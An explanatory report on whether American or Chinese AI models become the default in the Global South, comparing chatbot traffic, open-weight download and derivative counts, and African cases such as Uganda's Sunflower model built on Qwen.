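# Which Countries' AI Models Become the Default in the Global South

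## What does it mean for a country's models to become the default?

A default AI model is the one that people, developers or institutions use unless they make an effort to choose another. In most of Africa, South Asia and Latin America, that model comes from abroad, usually from the United States or China and sometimes from Europe. Few countries make competitive models. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, written when OpenAI's GPT-5 led the field, found only seven countries with a model among the world's top 200: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. Nearly all governments and firms elsewhere have to use another country's model, and often they don't actively choose which one, because it came with a phone or a software contract.

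### Weights, and what "open" covers

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often only part of a word, and companies that sell access to a model bill by the token. To train a model, its developer runs a huge quantity of text through it, and a training procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the program gets better at predicting the next token. The model picks up grammar and facts through this process rather than having them written in by hand. Together, the weights determine what the model outputs. *What are Weights?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes a trained model as essentially one specific configuration of these values. The developer then shapes how the model behaves and what it refuses in a later stage called post-training.

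A model's weights are a set of files, and anyone who has the files and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the files on servers that it controls or approves. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as examples. People use a closed model through an app, and other companies pay to have their software send it requests through an application programming interface (API). The developer decides how far customers may adapt the model, and it can raise the price or retire a version they rely on.

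Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model. Stanford HAI's *What is an Open-Weight Model?* explains that users can then run the model on their own computers, study how it works and modify it. Munga's examples are all Chinese (DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi), but American companies also publish open weights, such as Google's Gemma. Users pay no fee per request but must find and pay for the machines. Licences also differ. When Meta released the weights of its LLaMa model in February 2023, the terms ruled out commercial reuse, according to the Open Source Initiative, which sets standards for open software. PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* contrasts those terms with the looser ones on DeepSeek and Qwen, which developers adopted quickly.

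Open weights normally come without the training data. Policy articles sometimes get this wrong. Munga, for example, writes that readers can run an open-weight model "with its full training data". Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough* correctly explains that a company can release the weights, withhold the data and the training code, and still call the result open. James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist, argues there that outsiders cannot properly test, reproduce or challenge a model without the data. A few projects are more open. Ai2, an American non-profit, publishes the source code for OLMo and information about its training data. A ministry of agriculture can run Qwen on its own servers and check the answers one by one, but it cannot find out whether the model was trained on any text about the country's soils and crops.

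Downloading a model is valuable to small developers because they can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to a language or a task. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch, so most developers start from somebody else's model, called the base model. Sunbird AI in Uganda built its multilingual model Sunflower on Qwen 3. For newer work it used Gemma. Munga reports that Gemma's smaller versions cost about as much to train, need less computing power to run and fit on phones.

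A model is only one layer of a working AI service. The full set of layers, usually called the AI stack, consists of chips, data centres, a cloud service that rents out computing, the model, and the application people see. Different countries can supply different layers. Microsoft estimates that the United States and China together host 86% of the world's data-centre capacity, so a developer in Lagos who picks a Chinese model may well run it on an American company's machines.

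### Three kinds of default

Claims that one country is "winning" the Global South usually run together three choices that different people make.

One kind of default is the chatbot a person opens. Users choose it themselves, but other companies have often narrowed the choice. A phone maker can preinstall an assistant, and a mobile operator can bundle a chatbot subscription with a data plan. The owner of a messaging app can build a chatbot into it, as Meta has done with WhatsApp, so that asking a question is as easy as sending a message. Someone with a cheap phone and metered data has good reason to use what is already there. People who look for a chatbot themselves mostly end up with a free app or website, and they see no difference between a model with open weights and one without.

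By contrast, a programmer or small team choosing a base model to build on usually tries several, then either downloads one for free or pays for an API. The people who use the resulting product rarely learn which model it runs on, so the team chooses for all of them. Munga argues that African developers adopt Qwen for its price and fit, not because it is Chinese. Sunbird's use of Gemma supports that reading, although one developer is weak evidence about African developers in general.

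A model can also become the default when a ministry or a large firm buys a system that includes it. Officials or an IT department choose the system, by tender or direct contract, and they generally buy a package of cloud storage, office software, technical support, and an assistant that runs on whatever model the supplier has selected. A vendor that already handles a ministry's email can add the assistant at the next renewal. Procurement staff may never assess the model separately, and the civil servants who use it have no part in the decision.

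An invented case shows how the three kinds of default can differ. Achieng, a student in western Kenya, revises for her exams with an American chatbot. Her uncle, who grows maize, sends his questions to an AI farm adviser. A Nairobi start-up built it by fine-tuning a Chinese open-weight model on leaflets in Swahili and Dholuo. Their county government keeps its land records on a rented American cloud, and its clerks draft letters with the AI assistant included in the contract.

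In this county, the chatbots people open by name are American by default, while the models local developers build on are Chinese. The county's offices also rely on the United States, but for cloud services, and an American cloud company could host a Chinese open-weight model as easily as anyone else. If the American chatbot company withdrew from Kenya, Achieng would lose her tutor the same evening. The start-up behind her uncle's adviser has its own copy of the weights, so he would notice nothing unless it runs that copy on a rented American server. If the Chinese laboratory stopped publishing new models, his adviser would keep working but slowly fall behind.

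### How many people this concerns

The Global South here means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, though sources define it differently. Microsoft publishes the most regular count of AI users, and its latest report covers the second quarter of 2026. The Thai news site RYT9 describes that report's Global North as the wealthy industrial countries, such as the United States, Japan and South Korea, and its South as the developing countries that make up most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia. According to RYT9's September 2026 article, 18.8% of working-age people worldwide use generative AI, with 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South. A Chinese account of the report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives the same three figures and dates the report's release to 21 September. The earlier rows below come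 from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

The gap between North and South has grown in percentage points, which Microsoft describes as a widening divide. The ratio between them has hardly changed, from 1.75 to 1.78, because both grew by about a quarter from different starting levels.

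Microsoft must be counting China in the South. The three percentages for the second quarter fit together only if the North holds about a fifth of the world's working-age people, and China alone has nearly that many. On the same arithmetic, roughly two thirds of the world's AI users already live in the South, but a good part of them are Chinese. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the series, puts China's users above 195 million by mid-2025. The 16.2% therefore includes China as well as the countries that import their models.

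Microsoft attributes the South's lower rate of AI use to limited electricity, internet access and digital skills. About 66% of people in the South are online, compared with 90% in the North. The technical paper partly supports this explanation. In the 15 economies with the lowest internet access for which Misra and colleagues had usable data, 23% of people who were online used AI, compared with 20% in the other countries. In Pakistan, 10% of working-age people use AI, but the figure is 33% among those with an internet connection.

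These estimates are rougher than their decimal places suggest. Misra and colleagues start from usage records that Windows computers send to Microsoft, and take the share of users who visit any of nineteen AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Meta.ai. They multiply this by an estimate of how many people have a computer or tablet, then scale the result up for phones, assuming that people divide their AI use between phone and computer as they divide the rest of their browsing. That assumption affects the estimates most where phones dominate, as they do in much of the South. Several large countries also have no estimate of their own. Nigeria, Ghana and at least nine other West African countries share one regional average, 8.71%. The choice of services matters just as much. The list includes Achieng's chatbot but not her uncle's farm adviser, so the series measures the first kind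 of default and provides little information about the other two.

Estimates of AI use in Kenya vary widely. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) cites that figure alongside 8.7% from another major report. The higher figure is the share of online adults who report having used at least one AI tool in the past month. Misra and colleagues' estimate for Kenya, using data running to mid-2025, is 7.8% of all working-age people, or 21.7% when they divide by the online population instead. The choice of denominator therefore explains some of the difference, but not most of it. The rest probably comes from who answers surveys about internet use, from counting a single try as use, and from how little data from Windows computers can capture in a country where people go online by phone. Adoption rates for African countries are therefore hard to interpret unless they are quoted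 with who was counted and what qualified as use.

### Why the maker's country might matter

Governments in Washington and Beijing clearly think it matters whose models become the default. Munga recounts that Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which sells this technology, told the US Senate in 2025 that America had to win a race to spread its technology as well as to invent it. The most direct concern is leverage, because a company that runs a closed model can stop serving a country, or its own government can order it to, while nobody can recall weights that a developer has already downloaded. Another concern is money, because API fees and cloud rents go to the supplier's country every year, including some income that might have paid for engineers and data centres at home. The last concern, influence on users' views, is harder to see from the outside. A model's training text and post-training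 affect how it answers questions about politics, religion or family life, and a student or farmer who relies on it may assume those answers are neutral.

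## Whose models are used most in the Global South, and how good are the figures?

American companies run most of the chatbots that people in the Global South use, and Chinese companies publish most of the models that developers download and adapt. Researchers have country-by-country estimates of chatbot use, some of them poor, but for developers' use of models they have worldwide totals and almost nothing specific to India, Nigeria or Brazil.

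### Visits to chatbot websites

The broadest comparison of chatbots uses web traffic. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tracks monthly visits from 135 countries to the websites of seven American and thirteen Chinese services between April 2024 and August 2025. Its figures come from Similarweb, which estimates traffic from a sample of devices around the world. Monthly visits more than tripled over the period, from 2.4 billion to nearly 8.2 billion, and American services received about 93% of them in August 2025. Services based in neither country, including European chatbots, had 0.15% of the traffic.

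Chinese services had one burst of very fast growth. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a free model that came close to the best American ones. Visits to Chinese sites rose from 136 million in December 2024 to 763 million in February 2025, and their share of all visits rose from 3% to 13%. By August their share had fallen to about 6%, because visits to Chinese sites declined while visits to American sites kept growing.

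From January to August 2025, Chinese services averaged more than 10% of visits in 30 countries and more than 20% in 11. Before R1's release, they had a meaningful share only in mainland China and Hong Kong. The averages include the February peak, so fewer than 30 countries were probably still above 10% by August. In the other 105 countries, Chinese services averaged less than 10% of visits even with the peak included.

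A single figure for the Global South would hide regional differences. Chinese sites' share of traffic grew most in Russia and in parts of the Middle East, Africa and South America. In Yemen, it rose from 5.1% to 35.3%, though American sites still had most of the traffic. In most of South Asia, the gain was five percentage points or less, the lowest band on Wang and Siler-Evans's map.

Poorer countries turned to Chinese chatbots more than rich ones did, but the tendency is weak. In 2024 the Chinese share had no relation to income per head (a correlation of −0.04). After R1 the correlation was −0.25, which is statistically significant and held after controlling for the previous year's share and political regime. A correlation of that size means income accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in the Chinese share between countries. Wang and Siler-Evans also considered price, language support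 and diplomacy, and concluded that none of them explains the pattern well.

A count of website visits includes visits through a phone's browser but leaves out several other kinds of use, including use through apps. As a check, Wang and Siler-Evans cite app-download data from Sensor Tower, according to which people had installed DeepSeek about a tenth as often as ChatGPT and Gemini combined by June 2025. That is close to the web figure, but it is a worldwide number, so it is weak evidence that the web figures are accurate for any one country where most people go online by phone.

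The count also misses models inside other products. Someone who asks Meta's assistant a question in WhatsApp, or has Microsoft's Copilot rewrite a paragraph in Word, never visits a chatbot's website. Most of the big products of this kind are American, so omitting them probably understates the American share. Software that runs on a downloaded model leaves no web visit either. This understates the Chinese share, because the leading Chinese models are open-weight while most of the leading American ones are closed. Nobody knows which undercount is larger. Sampling is another problem, because Similarweb keeps its method private and was missing so much country-level data for sites with under a million visits a month that Wang and Siler-Evans dropped those sites.

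These errors could shift the worldwide split by several points, but they are very unlikely to reverse a lead of 93 to 6. The figures for single countries are less reliable, particularly where few people use chatbots.

### Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's share

The best-known figures on a single Chinese chatbot come from a map in Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), which puts DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. American services restrict or withhold access in several of these countries, so DeepSeek faced less competition there than in Kenya or Peru.

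A model with a large market share can still have few users if the market is small. Microsoft estimates that 6.1% of working-age Cubans used AI in the second half of 2025. If DeepSeek's 49% market share in Cuba means 49% of those users (the report does not define "market share"), about 3% of working-age Cubans used DeepSeek. The same calculation gives 3.4% for Russia and just under 5% for Belarus.

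Microsoft's map shades African countries in bands, such as 11–15% or 16–20%, rather than giving a number for each. Microsoft estimates in the text that DeepSeek use is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions, but does not give the level in those regions. Press reports have given exact and conflicting percentages for Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, although Microsoft's report has no DeepSeek figure for either country. Second-hand numbers in this field are prone to error. For example, RYT9 reports that 73.3% of people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in the second quarter of 2026, while 凤凰网 gives 70.1%, which is Microsoft's figure for the previous quarter.

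Behind these estimates are the same Windows usage records that Microsoft uses to count AI users, and the details of how it adjusts them matter here. Misra and colleagues keep only people who use their computer for at least 90 minutes a month. In many countries, most users agree to send their records. Where fewer agree than the world average, the researchers mix in the global result:

estimate = (country's own figure × *r*) + (world average × (1 − *r*))

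Here *r* is the country's rate of agreement divided by the world's average rate. If people in a country agree half as often as average, half of that country's estimate comes from the rest of the world.

The factor for access to computers ranges from 0.1 in the country with the fewest computers and tablets per person to 1 in the best-supplied tenth of countries. The researchers chose the 0.1 minimum themselves, to keep estimates for the poorest countries from being unrealistically low. When scaling up for phones, they replace a country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic with the regional average if the ratio is more than 1.8 times that average. Finally, they subtract an estimate of the number of people they have counted on both devices. These corrections are modest for Germany, but they account for most of the final number in a country where one person in twenty owns a computer.

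In Microsoft's table for the second half of 2025, 29 of the 46 African economies, including Nigeria, have one of four shared averages: 9.3% for twelve West African countries; 6.8% for eight in the east, including Ethiopia; 7.8% for five in the centre; and 9.7% for Angola, Madagascar, Malawi and Mozambique. Misra and colleagues pool countries in this way when data are thin or populations small, so the 0.6-point rise shown for Nigeria is the rise in the West African average.

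These methods estimate how many people use any AI service, but Misra and colleagues describe no method for dividing those people between DeepSeek and its rivals. If Africans mostly use DeepSeek through its phone app and ChatGPT through a browser on an office computer, or the other way round, Windows records will give the wrong split, and scaling for phones will not correct it. Bright Simons, a Ghanaian technology analyst, has objected that nobody can measure DeepSeek's African share rigorously, and Microsoft's own documentation largely supports him. Misra and colleagues also warn that their records are limited in Russia and China, which makes the published shares for those countries weaker.

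Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells Copilot and rents out the cloud computing that other American models run on, and a map of Chinese gains in Africa supports the case its president made to the Senate. There is no sign that the company has distorted the figures, but outsiders can't check them because the raw records are private.

Microsoft and RAND both find DeepSeek strong in Russia and parts of Africa and weak in Europe, but they disagree about how much it is used. China has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people, and Microsoft estimates that they use AI at the world rate of 16.3%. If 89% of China's AI users were on DeepSeek, then about one in six AI users worldwide was a DeepSeek user in China. RAND's Wang and Siler-Evans attribute only 6% of website visits to all Chinese services combined. Heavy use of apps in China could explain much of the difference,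 as could poor data on China in either source. The regional pattern is therefore more believable than the percentages.

Both sets of shares are also old. RAND's end in August 2025, and Microsoft's cover 2025. Microsoft updated its count of AI users for the first quarter of 2026 but did not update DeepSeek's share. The chatbot companies have the best data because they know where their requests come from. But if OpenAI, Google or Anthropic published its own user counts by country, they would show only where that company is popular. Calculating its market share would require comparable counts from the others.

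### What developers download and adapt

Most counts of open-weight models come from Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish and download them. The site grew to 13 million users and more than two million public models in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026).

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 of those models, all of which generate text and came out after ChatGPT. It leaves out the many small models for other tasks, such as sorting text or drawing pictures. By March 2026, developers had downloaded the models it tracks 2.04 billion times, six times the total a year earlier.

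| Maker's region | Downloads to March 2025 | Downloads to March 2026 | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 56% |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 36% |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 8% |

Chinese models passed American ones in late July 2025, the second change of leader since ChatGPT's release. In the first phase, from late 2023, developers mostly downloaded European models, in practice two from the French company Mistral. Meta's Llama 3 began an American phase in 2024, helped by a permissive licence and a wide range of sizes. The Chinese phase followed the release of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. In each phase, the leading region had more than half of both downloads and new derivatives.

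A derivative is a stronger sign of adoption than a download, because someone has modified the model and published the result. Lambert and Brand identify derivatives from a label in which the publisher names the base model, and they exclude any with five or fewer downloads. China's share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, while Europe's fell from a peak of 58% to 4%. In February 2026, Qwen alone was the base for 69% of new derivatives, nearly all of China's share. Llama's share had fallen to 11%, from 44% in August 2024.

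Hugging Face's summer 2026 report gives a running total of derivatives instead of a monthly share. As Constellation Research quotes it, the site held 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, and developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. Google looks much stronger here than in Lambert and Brand's data, where its Gemma models account for about a tenth of new derivatives. A running total counts old derivatives as well as new ones, and Hugging Face's count for Google probably includes models that predate ChatGPT, which Lambert and Brand exclude.

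Alibaba's own figures are larger still. Fortune (2026) reported the company's statement that Qwen had more than 3 billion downloads in six months and over 300,000 derivatives, and compared the downloads with Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba's derivative count is twice Hugging Face's, so the company must be counting something broader, perhaps including other download sites. Its download total can't safely be compared with Google's or Meta's until someone counts all three the same way.

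### Why a download is not a user

Hugging Face records a download whenever any program requests a model's files. A company that automatically tests its software every night may add a download of the same small model each time, while a bank that downloads a model once, copies it to its own servers and offers it to two million customers adds only one. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, which uses data from the same project as *The ATOM Report*, calls downloads a "very noisy metric" but the best one available.

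In one extreme case, programs fetched a small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 1.55 billion times in seven months, according to a summary of Hugging Face's summer report on news.baeke.info (2026). That is three quarters of the downloads that all 1,500 of Lambert and Brand's models received in more than two years. The model turns text into lists of numbers so that search software can compare passages, and it doesn't generate text. A lot of software fetches it automatically, without anyone choosing it each time. Lambert and Brand leave such models out, which is one reason their figures are more useful than raw totals.

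Size still skews their results. Models with under 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads they track, and Qwen's lead depends on its small models. In February 2026 six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia and three Chinese laboratories combined. This skew is not simply an error, since a small model may well be the right choice for a team in Kampala with one graphics card. But among the largest models, DeepSeek's are the most used. Newer American models, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, have also done better for their size than many Chinese rivals.

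The bigger problem is that the figures don't show which base models developers use in any Global South country. Lambert and Brand classify downloads as Chinese, American or European by the headquarters of the company that made the model, and Hugging Face's totals for Qwen and Google are also sorted by maker. Munga writes that developers "especially in Africa and the Global South" are moving from closed American models to Chinese open-weight ones, and cites Hugging Face's 150,000 Qwen derivatives as evidence. But all of those derivatives could have been made in China or the United States. The claim may still be right, but its support consists of individual cases and reporting.

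### The same data, very different percentages

Published shares for Chinese models range from under a tenth to nearly three quarters, mostly because they are percentages of different things. OODA Loop's *China leapfrogs US in global market for ‘open’ AI models* summarises a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face, which found that new Chinese open models had 17% of downloads over a year, against 15.8% for American developers. Lambert and Brand report a much wider gap, 56% to 36%. The results differ mainly because the totals include different models. In the MIT study, two thirds of downloads went to models from neither group, whereas Lambert and Brand count only models from selected companies and laboratories in three regions.

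Figures from OpenRouter cause the most confusion. OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to many models, open and closed, through a single API, and it publishes the number of tokens each model handles. Unlike download counts, these figures measure actual use. Lambert and Brand report that the Chinese share on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026, but that is a share of tokens going to the ten most used open models each month. It excludes closed models such as GPT and Claude, as well as open models outside the top ten. Meta's share drops from 37.4% to zero in the same series because no version of Llama was still in the top ten, although some developers were still using it.

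The figure was much lower as a share of all tokens on OpenRouter. Wang and Siler-Evans put it at roughly 16% in August 2025. That December, *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (Shah, 2025) presented a figure of nearly 30% as a share of worldwide use, citing a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The figure covers only OpenRouter's customers, who are mostly developers willing to switch between models, and leaves out companies that contract directly with OpenAI or Google. Shah also gives models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5 about 70%, which leaves almost nothing for Llama, Gemma or Mistral, so the 30% is probably either a short-lived peak or a figure for open models from every country.

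Token totals also give extra weight to a few kinds of work. A programming assistant reading a large codebase can use more tokens in an afternoon than a whole school of pupils asking questions.

Scientific papers offer a smaller but cleaner sample, because researchers report which model they used. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for model names, then trained software to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Among papers that used a single model family, the share using OpenAI's GPT fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026. Qwen reached 22.0%, while Llama had 8.6% and Mistral 0.8%.

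Dunivin then separated the papers by authorship, which the download data do not allow. After adjustment for other differences between papers, Chinese open-weight models were used in 37.1% of the 2026 papers linked to a Chinese institution and 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. The second group used other open-weight models about twice as often, in 18.5% of papers. Much of the worldwide enthusiasm for Qwen, at least in science, therefore comes from researchers in China. If downloads and derivatives follow the same pattern, the totals overstate how far Chinese models have become the default elsewhere. Scientists are not typical users, though, and Dunivin's second group combines universities in rich countries, such as Stanford, with those in the Global South, such as the University of Nairobi.

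### Fitting the measures together

| Chinese share | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 6% | Visits to chatbot websites from 135 countries, August 2025 | Wang and Siler-Evans |
| 9% | Papers using one model family, no visible link to China, 2026 (open-weight models only) | Dunivin |
| 16% | All tokens on OpenRouter, August 2025 | Wang and Siler-Evans |
| 17% | Downloads over one year (new open models only) | OODA Loop |
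| 56% | Downloads of about 1,500 text models up to March 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
| 70% | New derivatives of those models, February 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
| 73% | OpenRouter tokens going to each month's top ten open models, January 2026 | Lambert and Brand |

The highest figures for the Chinese share all come from comparisons among prominent open-weight models. The share is much lower when the comparison includes closed models or the count covers the general public. These figures are compatible, because a country can lead in downloadable models while most use is of closed models made elsewhere.

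In the Kenyan county from the earlier example, Achieng's revision sessions would appear in RAND's data only if she used a browser rather than the app. The start-up that built her uncle's farm adviser would add perhaps one download to Qwen's total, and one derivative if it published its version. Ten thousand farmers could then use the adviser every day without changing any number in the table. The county clerks' use of the assistant that came with their office software would not be counted in any of these measures.

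Among public chatbots, American models are almost certainly the default in most of the Global South. Their lead is so wide that it would disappear only if nearly all the known errors in the figures overstated it. Cuba is a likely exception. DeepSeek clearly has a following in parts of Africa and the Middle East, but nobody can reliably estimate its size yet.

Among open-weight models, Chinese models have led worldwide in downloads, derivatives and OpenRouter token use since the summer of 2025. It's reasonable to expect the same in the Global South, where small models that are free to license suit small budgets, but this is an extrapolation from worldwide figures. The comparison also leaves out developers who pay for closed models through an API. Wang and Siler-Evans estimate that API sales made up about 28% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and about 85% of Anthropic's. Nobody has published a count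 of how many software teams in Lagos, Dhaka or São Paulo build on GPT or Gemini and how many on Qwen, so we can't tell from worldwide downloads which country's models are the default for developers there.

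## What have African governments and firms chosen?

African developers who explain their choice of model usually mention its price, how well it handles local languages and whether they are allowed to adapt it. Several use both Chinese and American models. African governments have signed AI agreements with China and the United States, but most of the known agreements are statements of intent. Few organisations describe what they compared before choosing, and the best documented case is Uganda's Sunflower model.

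### How Uganda got its own model

Ugandans speak about 40 languages, most of which the leading chatbots handle badly or not at all. The head of Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, has said big technology companies will not cover these languages because "they're not economically viable". China Media Project, a research group that quotes the remark, reports that Uganda's government partnered with Sunbird in 2023. Aminah Zawedde, the permanent secretary of the ICT ministry, launched the language model Sunflower on 11 October 2025 (Amonimo, 2025, *Uganda Launches AI Language Model That Beats ChatGPT at Local Languages*).

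*Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Sunbird adapted Qwen 3 in two sizes, with 14 billion and 32 billion weights. They first collected text, much of it not online. They scanned out-of-print books, gathered Bible translations in 28 languages and transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station, Simba FM. After cleaning the text, they had about 750 million characters.

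The team then continued Qwen's original training, using this text. For the larger version, this took about eight hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips. The team next fine-tuned the model on sample translations, questions and answers. The model still got stuck repeating words and made up facts, so the team finally trained it on pairs of answers to make it more likely to give the better one. In one pair, the better answer gave the title of the king of Buganda as Kabaka, and the other wrongly gave it as Mwami.

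Sunflower translated more accurately than GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-3 and DeepSeek's chatbot in 24 of the 31 languages tested. Volunteers who tried it found that it missed slang and sometimes answered Dopadhola questions in Acholi, a related language with more training text.

Sunflower is a general model for translation and answering questions, though news reports usually describe it as a service that gives farmers weather forecasts and advice. Farming advice was one of 20 kinds of text in the team's tests. Sunbird also has a voice service for farmers in northern Uganda, built with a local non-profit, Amara Hub. Sunbird AI's *Artificial Intelligence With Social Impact* attributes that service to the organisation's speech and translation APIs but does not name Sunflower, so the farmers may be using other models.

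### Why Sunbird used Qwen, and later Gemma as well

Ernest Mwebaze, who developed Sunflower, is a former Google research scientist. According to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026), he tested Chinese and American models and found Qwen better at Ugandan languages, cheaper, and easier to customise with local data. Xinhua is the Chinese state news agency and has an interest in reporting that finding, but Radio France Internationale gives much the same account in *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (allAfrica, 2026). It adds that the American models included tools from Meta and Google.

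The published results support only part of this explanation. Before adaptation, Qwen 3 and Google's Gemma 3 were about equally poor at translating Ugandan languages, and each was ahead on one of the two main measures Akera and colleagues used. Any clear language advantage Qwen had must have appeared after the team began training it, or in tests they left out of this comparison. Price and ease of adaptation are therefore safer explanations.

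China Media Project incorrectly writes that Sunbird had made no public statement about building on Qwen. Akera and colleagues name Qwen 3 in the abstract of their paper, dated two days before the launch. They also name several American contributions to Sunbird's model, the best-known example of Chinese AI in Africa. The team transcribed the radio shows with a version of OpenAI's speech model, Whisper, and used a translation model from Meta to produce extra text in languages that had little. Their training data included a Google collection, and their funding came from the Hewlett Foundation in the United States and IDRC, a Canadian public agency.

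Sunbird also used Gemma for later work. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower Gemma4 E2B* describes a small model that accepts text, images and up to 30 seconds of speech, and covers 69 African languages, some of them poorly. The model is a preview, and Sunbird asks developers not to rely on it in finished products.

Reports disagree about why Sunbird made this change. Munga attributes it to Gemma's ability to run on phones and to learn from both speech and text, which matters where many people cannot read. According to allAfrica, Sunflower's developers used a Google model for another project because Sunflower had given answers favourable to Beijing about China's political system and avoided some sensitive questions.

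Both reasons may have played a part, but Sunbird did not abandon Qwen. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower Qwen3.5 9B* describes a version based on a newer Qwen model, so a break with Qwen for political reasons is unlikely. Sunbird also did not need Gemma just to handle speech, because its *Sunflower-Speech-Ultravox-32B* is a speech model that uses Qwen 3. Sunbird probably chose Gemma mainly because it combined speech and text in a model small enough for a phone.

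In August 2026 Sunbird AI had 48 models on Hugging Face. The 14-billion-parameter Sunflower had 869 downloads, the Qwen 3.5 version 783 and the Gemma version 563. Two speech-recognition models that Sunbird had adapted from OpenAI's Whisper had more than 5,000 each. Sunbird's most downloaded models are therefore built on an American model, though downloads are a poor guide to use.

### How firms divide the work

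Curacel, a Nigerian company that processes insurance claims and detects fraud, uses GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, for coding, data extraction, classification and some customer enquiries, and Western models for complex or sensitive work, according to allAfrica. Xinhua reports that Curacel found Chinese models comparable on high-volume tasks and cheaper, but does not say which work Curacel keeps on Western models. Neither account includes test results, so the comparison is the company's own judgement.

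In Kenya, Sentai Simons built JibuDocs on a Chinese model because he could not have afforded Claude. JibuDocs turns paper legal records into a searchable database. allAfrica's report from August 2026 and Xinhua's from October both use Sunflower, Curacel and a Kenyan project to digitise legal records as their main examples, so counting articles would overstate the amount of independent evidence.

*Africa's start-ups are building on Chinese AI* (McLeod, 2026) also reports a move towards Chinese models among African start-ups. In the article, Lexi Novitske of the investment firm Norrsken22 links the trend to the retreat of American private capital from the continent. A start-up with less money has more reason to pick a cheap model, whoever made it.

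Shikoh Gitau, who runs Qhala, a digital consultancy in Nairobi, says almost all developers of African-language models have chosen Chinese platforms such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi because training is faster and cheaper. 华侨网's *“训练速度快且成本低”，非洲开发者集体转向中国AI* (2026), a Chinese digest of a *Foreign Policy* article, reports her view. She knows many of these developers, but she is not neutral, because Qhala has hosted a Huawei sales presentation for DeepSeek.

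### Which base models African language models use

The best-known African language models do not fit Gitau's "almost all".

| Model | Maker | Languages | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower 14B and 32B | Sunbird AI, Uganda | 31 spoken in Uganda | Qwen 3 (Alibaba) |
| Sunflower Qwen3.5 9B | Sunbird AI, Uganda | Ugandan and other African languages | Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) |
| Sunflower Gemma4 E2B | Sunbird AI, Uganda | 69 | Gemma 4 (Google) |
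| Swahili Gemma 1B | Crane AI Labs | Swahili | Gemma 3 (Google) |
| N-ATLAS | Nigerian government | Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian English | Llama 3 (Meta) |
| InkubaLM | Lelapa AI, South Africa | Swahili, Yoruba, Hausa, isiZulu and isiXhosa | None |
| MORENA | Vambo AI, South Africa | 12 | None |

These seven models drew press coverage or had details published by their developers, so they can't show what share of African developers uses each base. But they show that developers who want an open-weight model have found usable ones from both the United States and China. In September 2025, Nigeria's government launched N-ATLAS, a fine-tuned version of an American model, under its own name. Uganda's government has also put its name on a fine-tuned version of a Chinese model.

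Crane AI Labs chose Gemma 3 because it was small enough to run on a phone and performed well for its size, according to Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap*. Google is as interested a party as Xinhua, so its account calls for the same caution. The account repeats an estimate that 3.8 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa go online mainly through cheap phones, which is about three times the region's population.

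The two South African companies trained their models from scratch, so neither relies on a foreign base model, but this meant building smaller models. InkubaLM has 0.4 billion weights, compared with 32 billion in the larger Sunflower, and InkubaLM was among the weakest models in Akera and colleagues' translation tests. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Lelapa AI Adds Voice Generation and Looks Beyond Africa* that Lelapa is now adding speech generation to its products and preparing to take its technology outside Africa.

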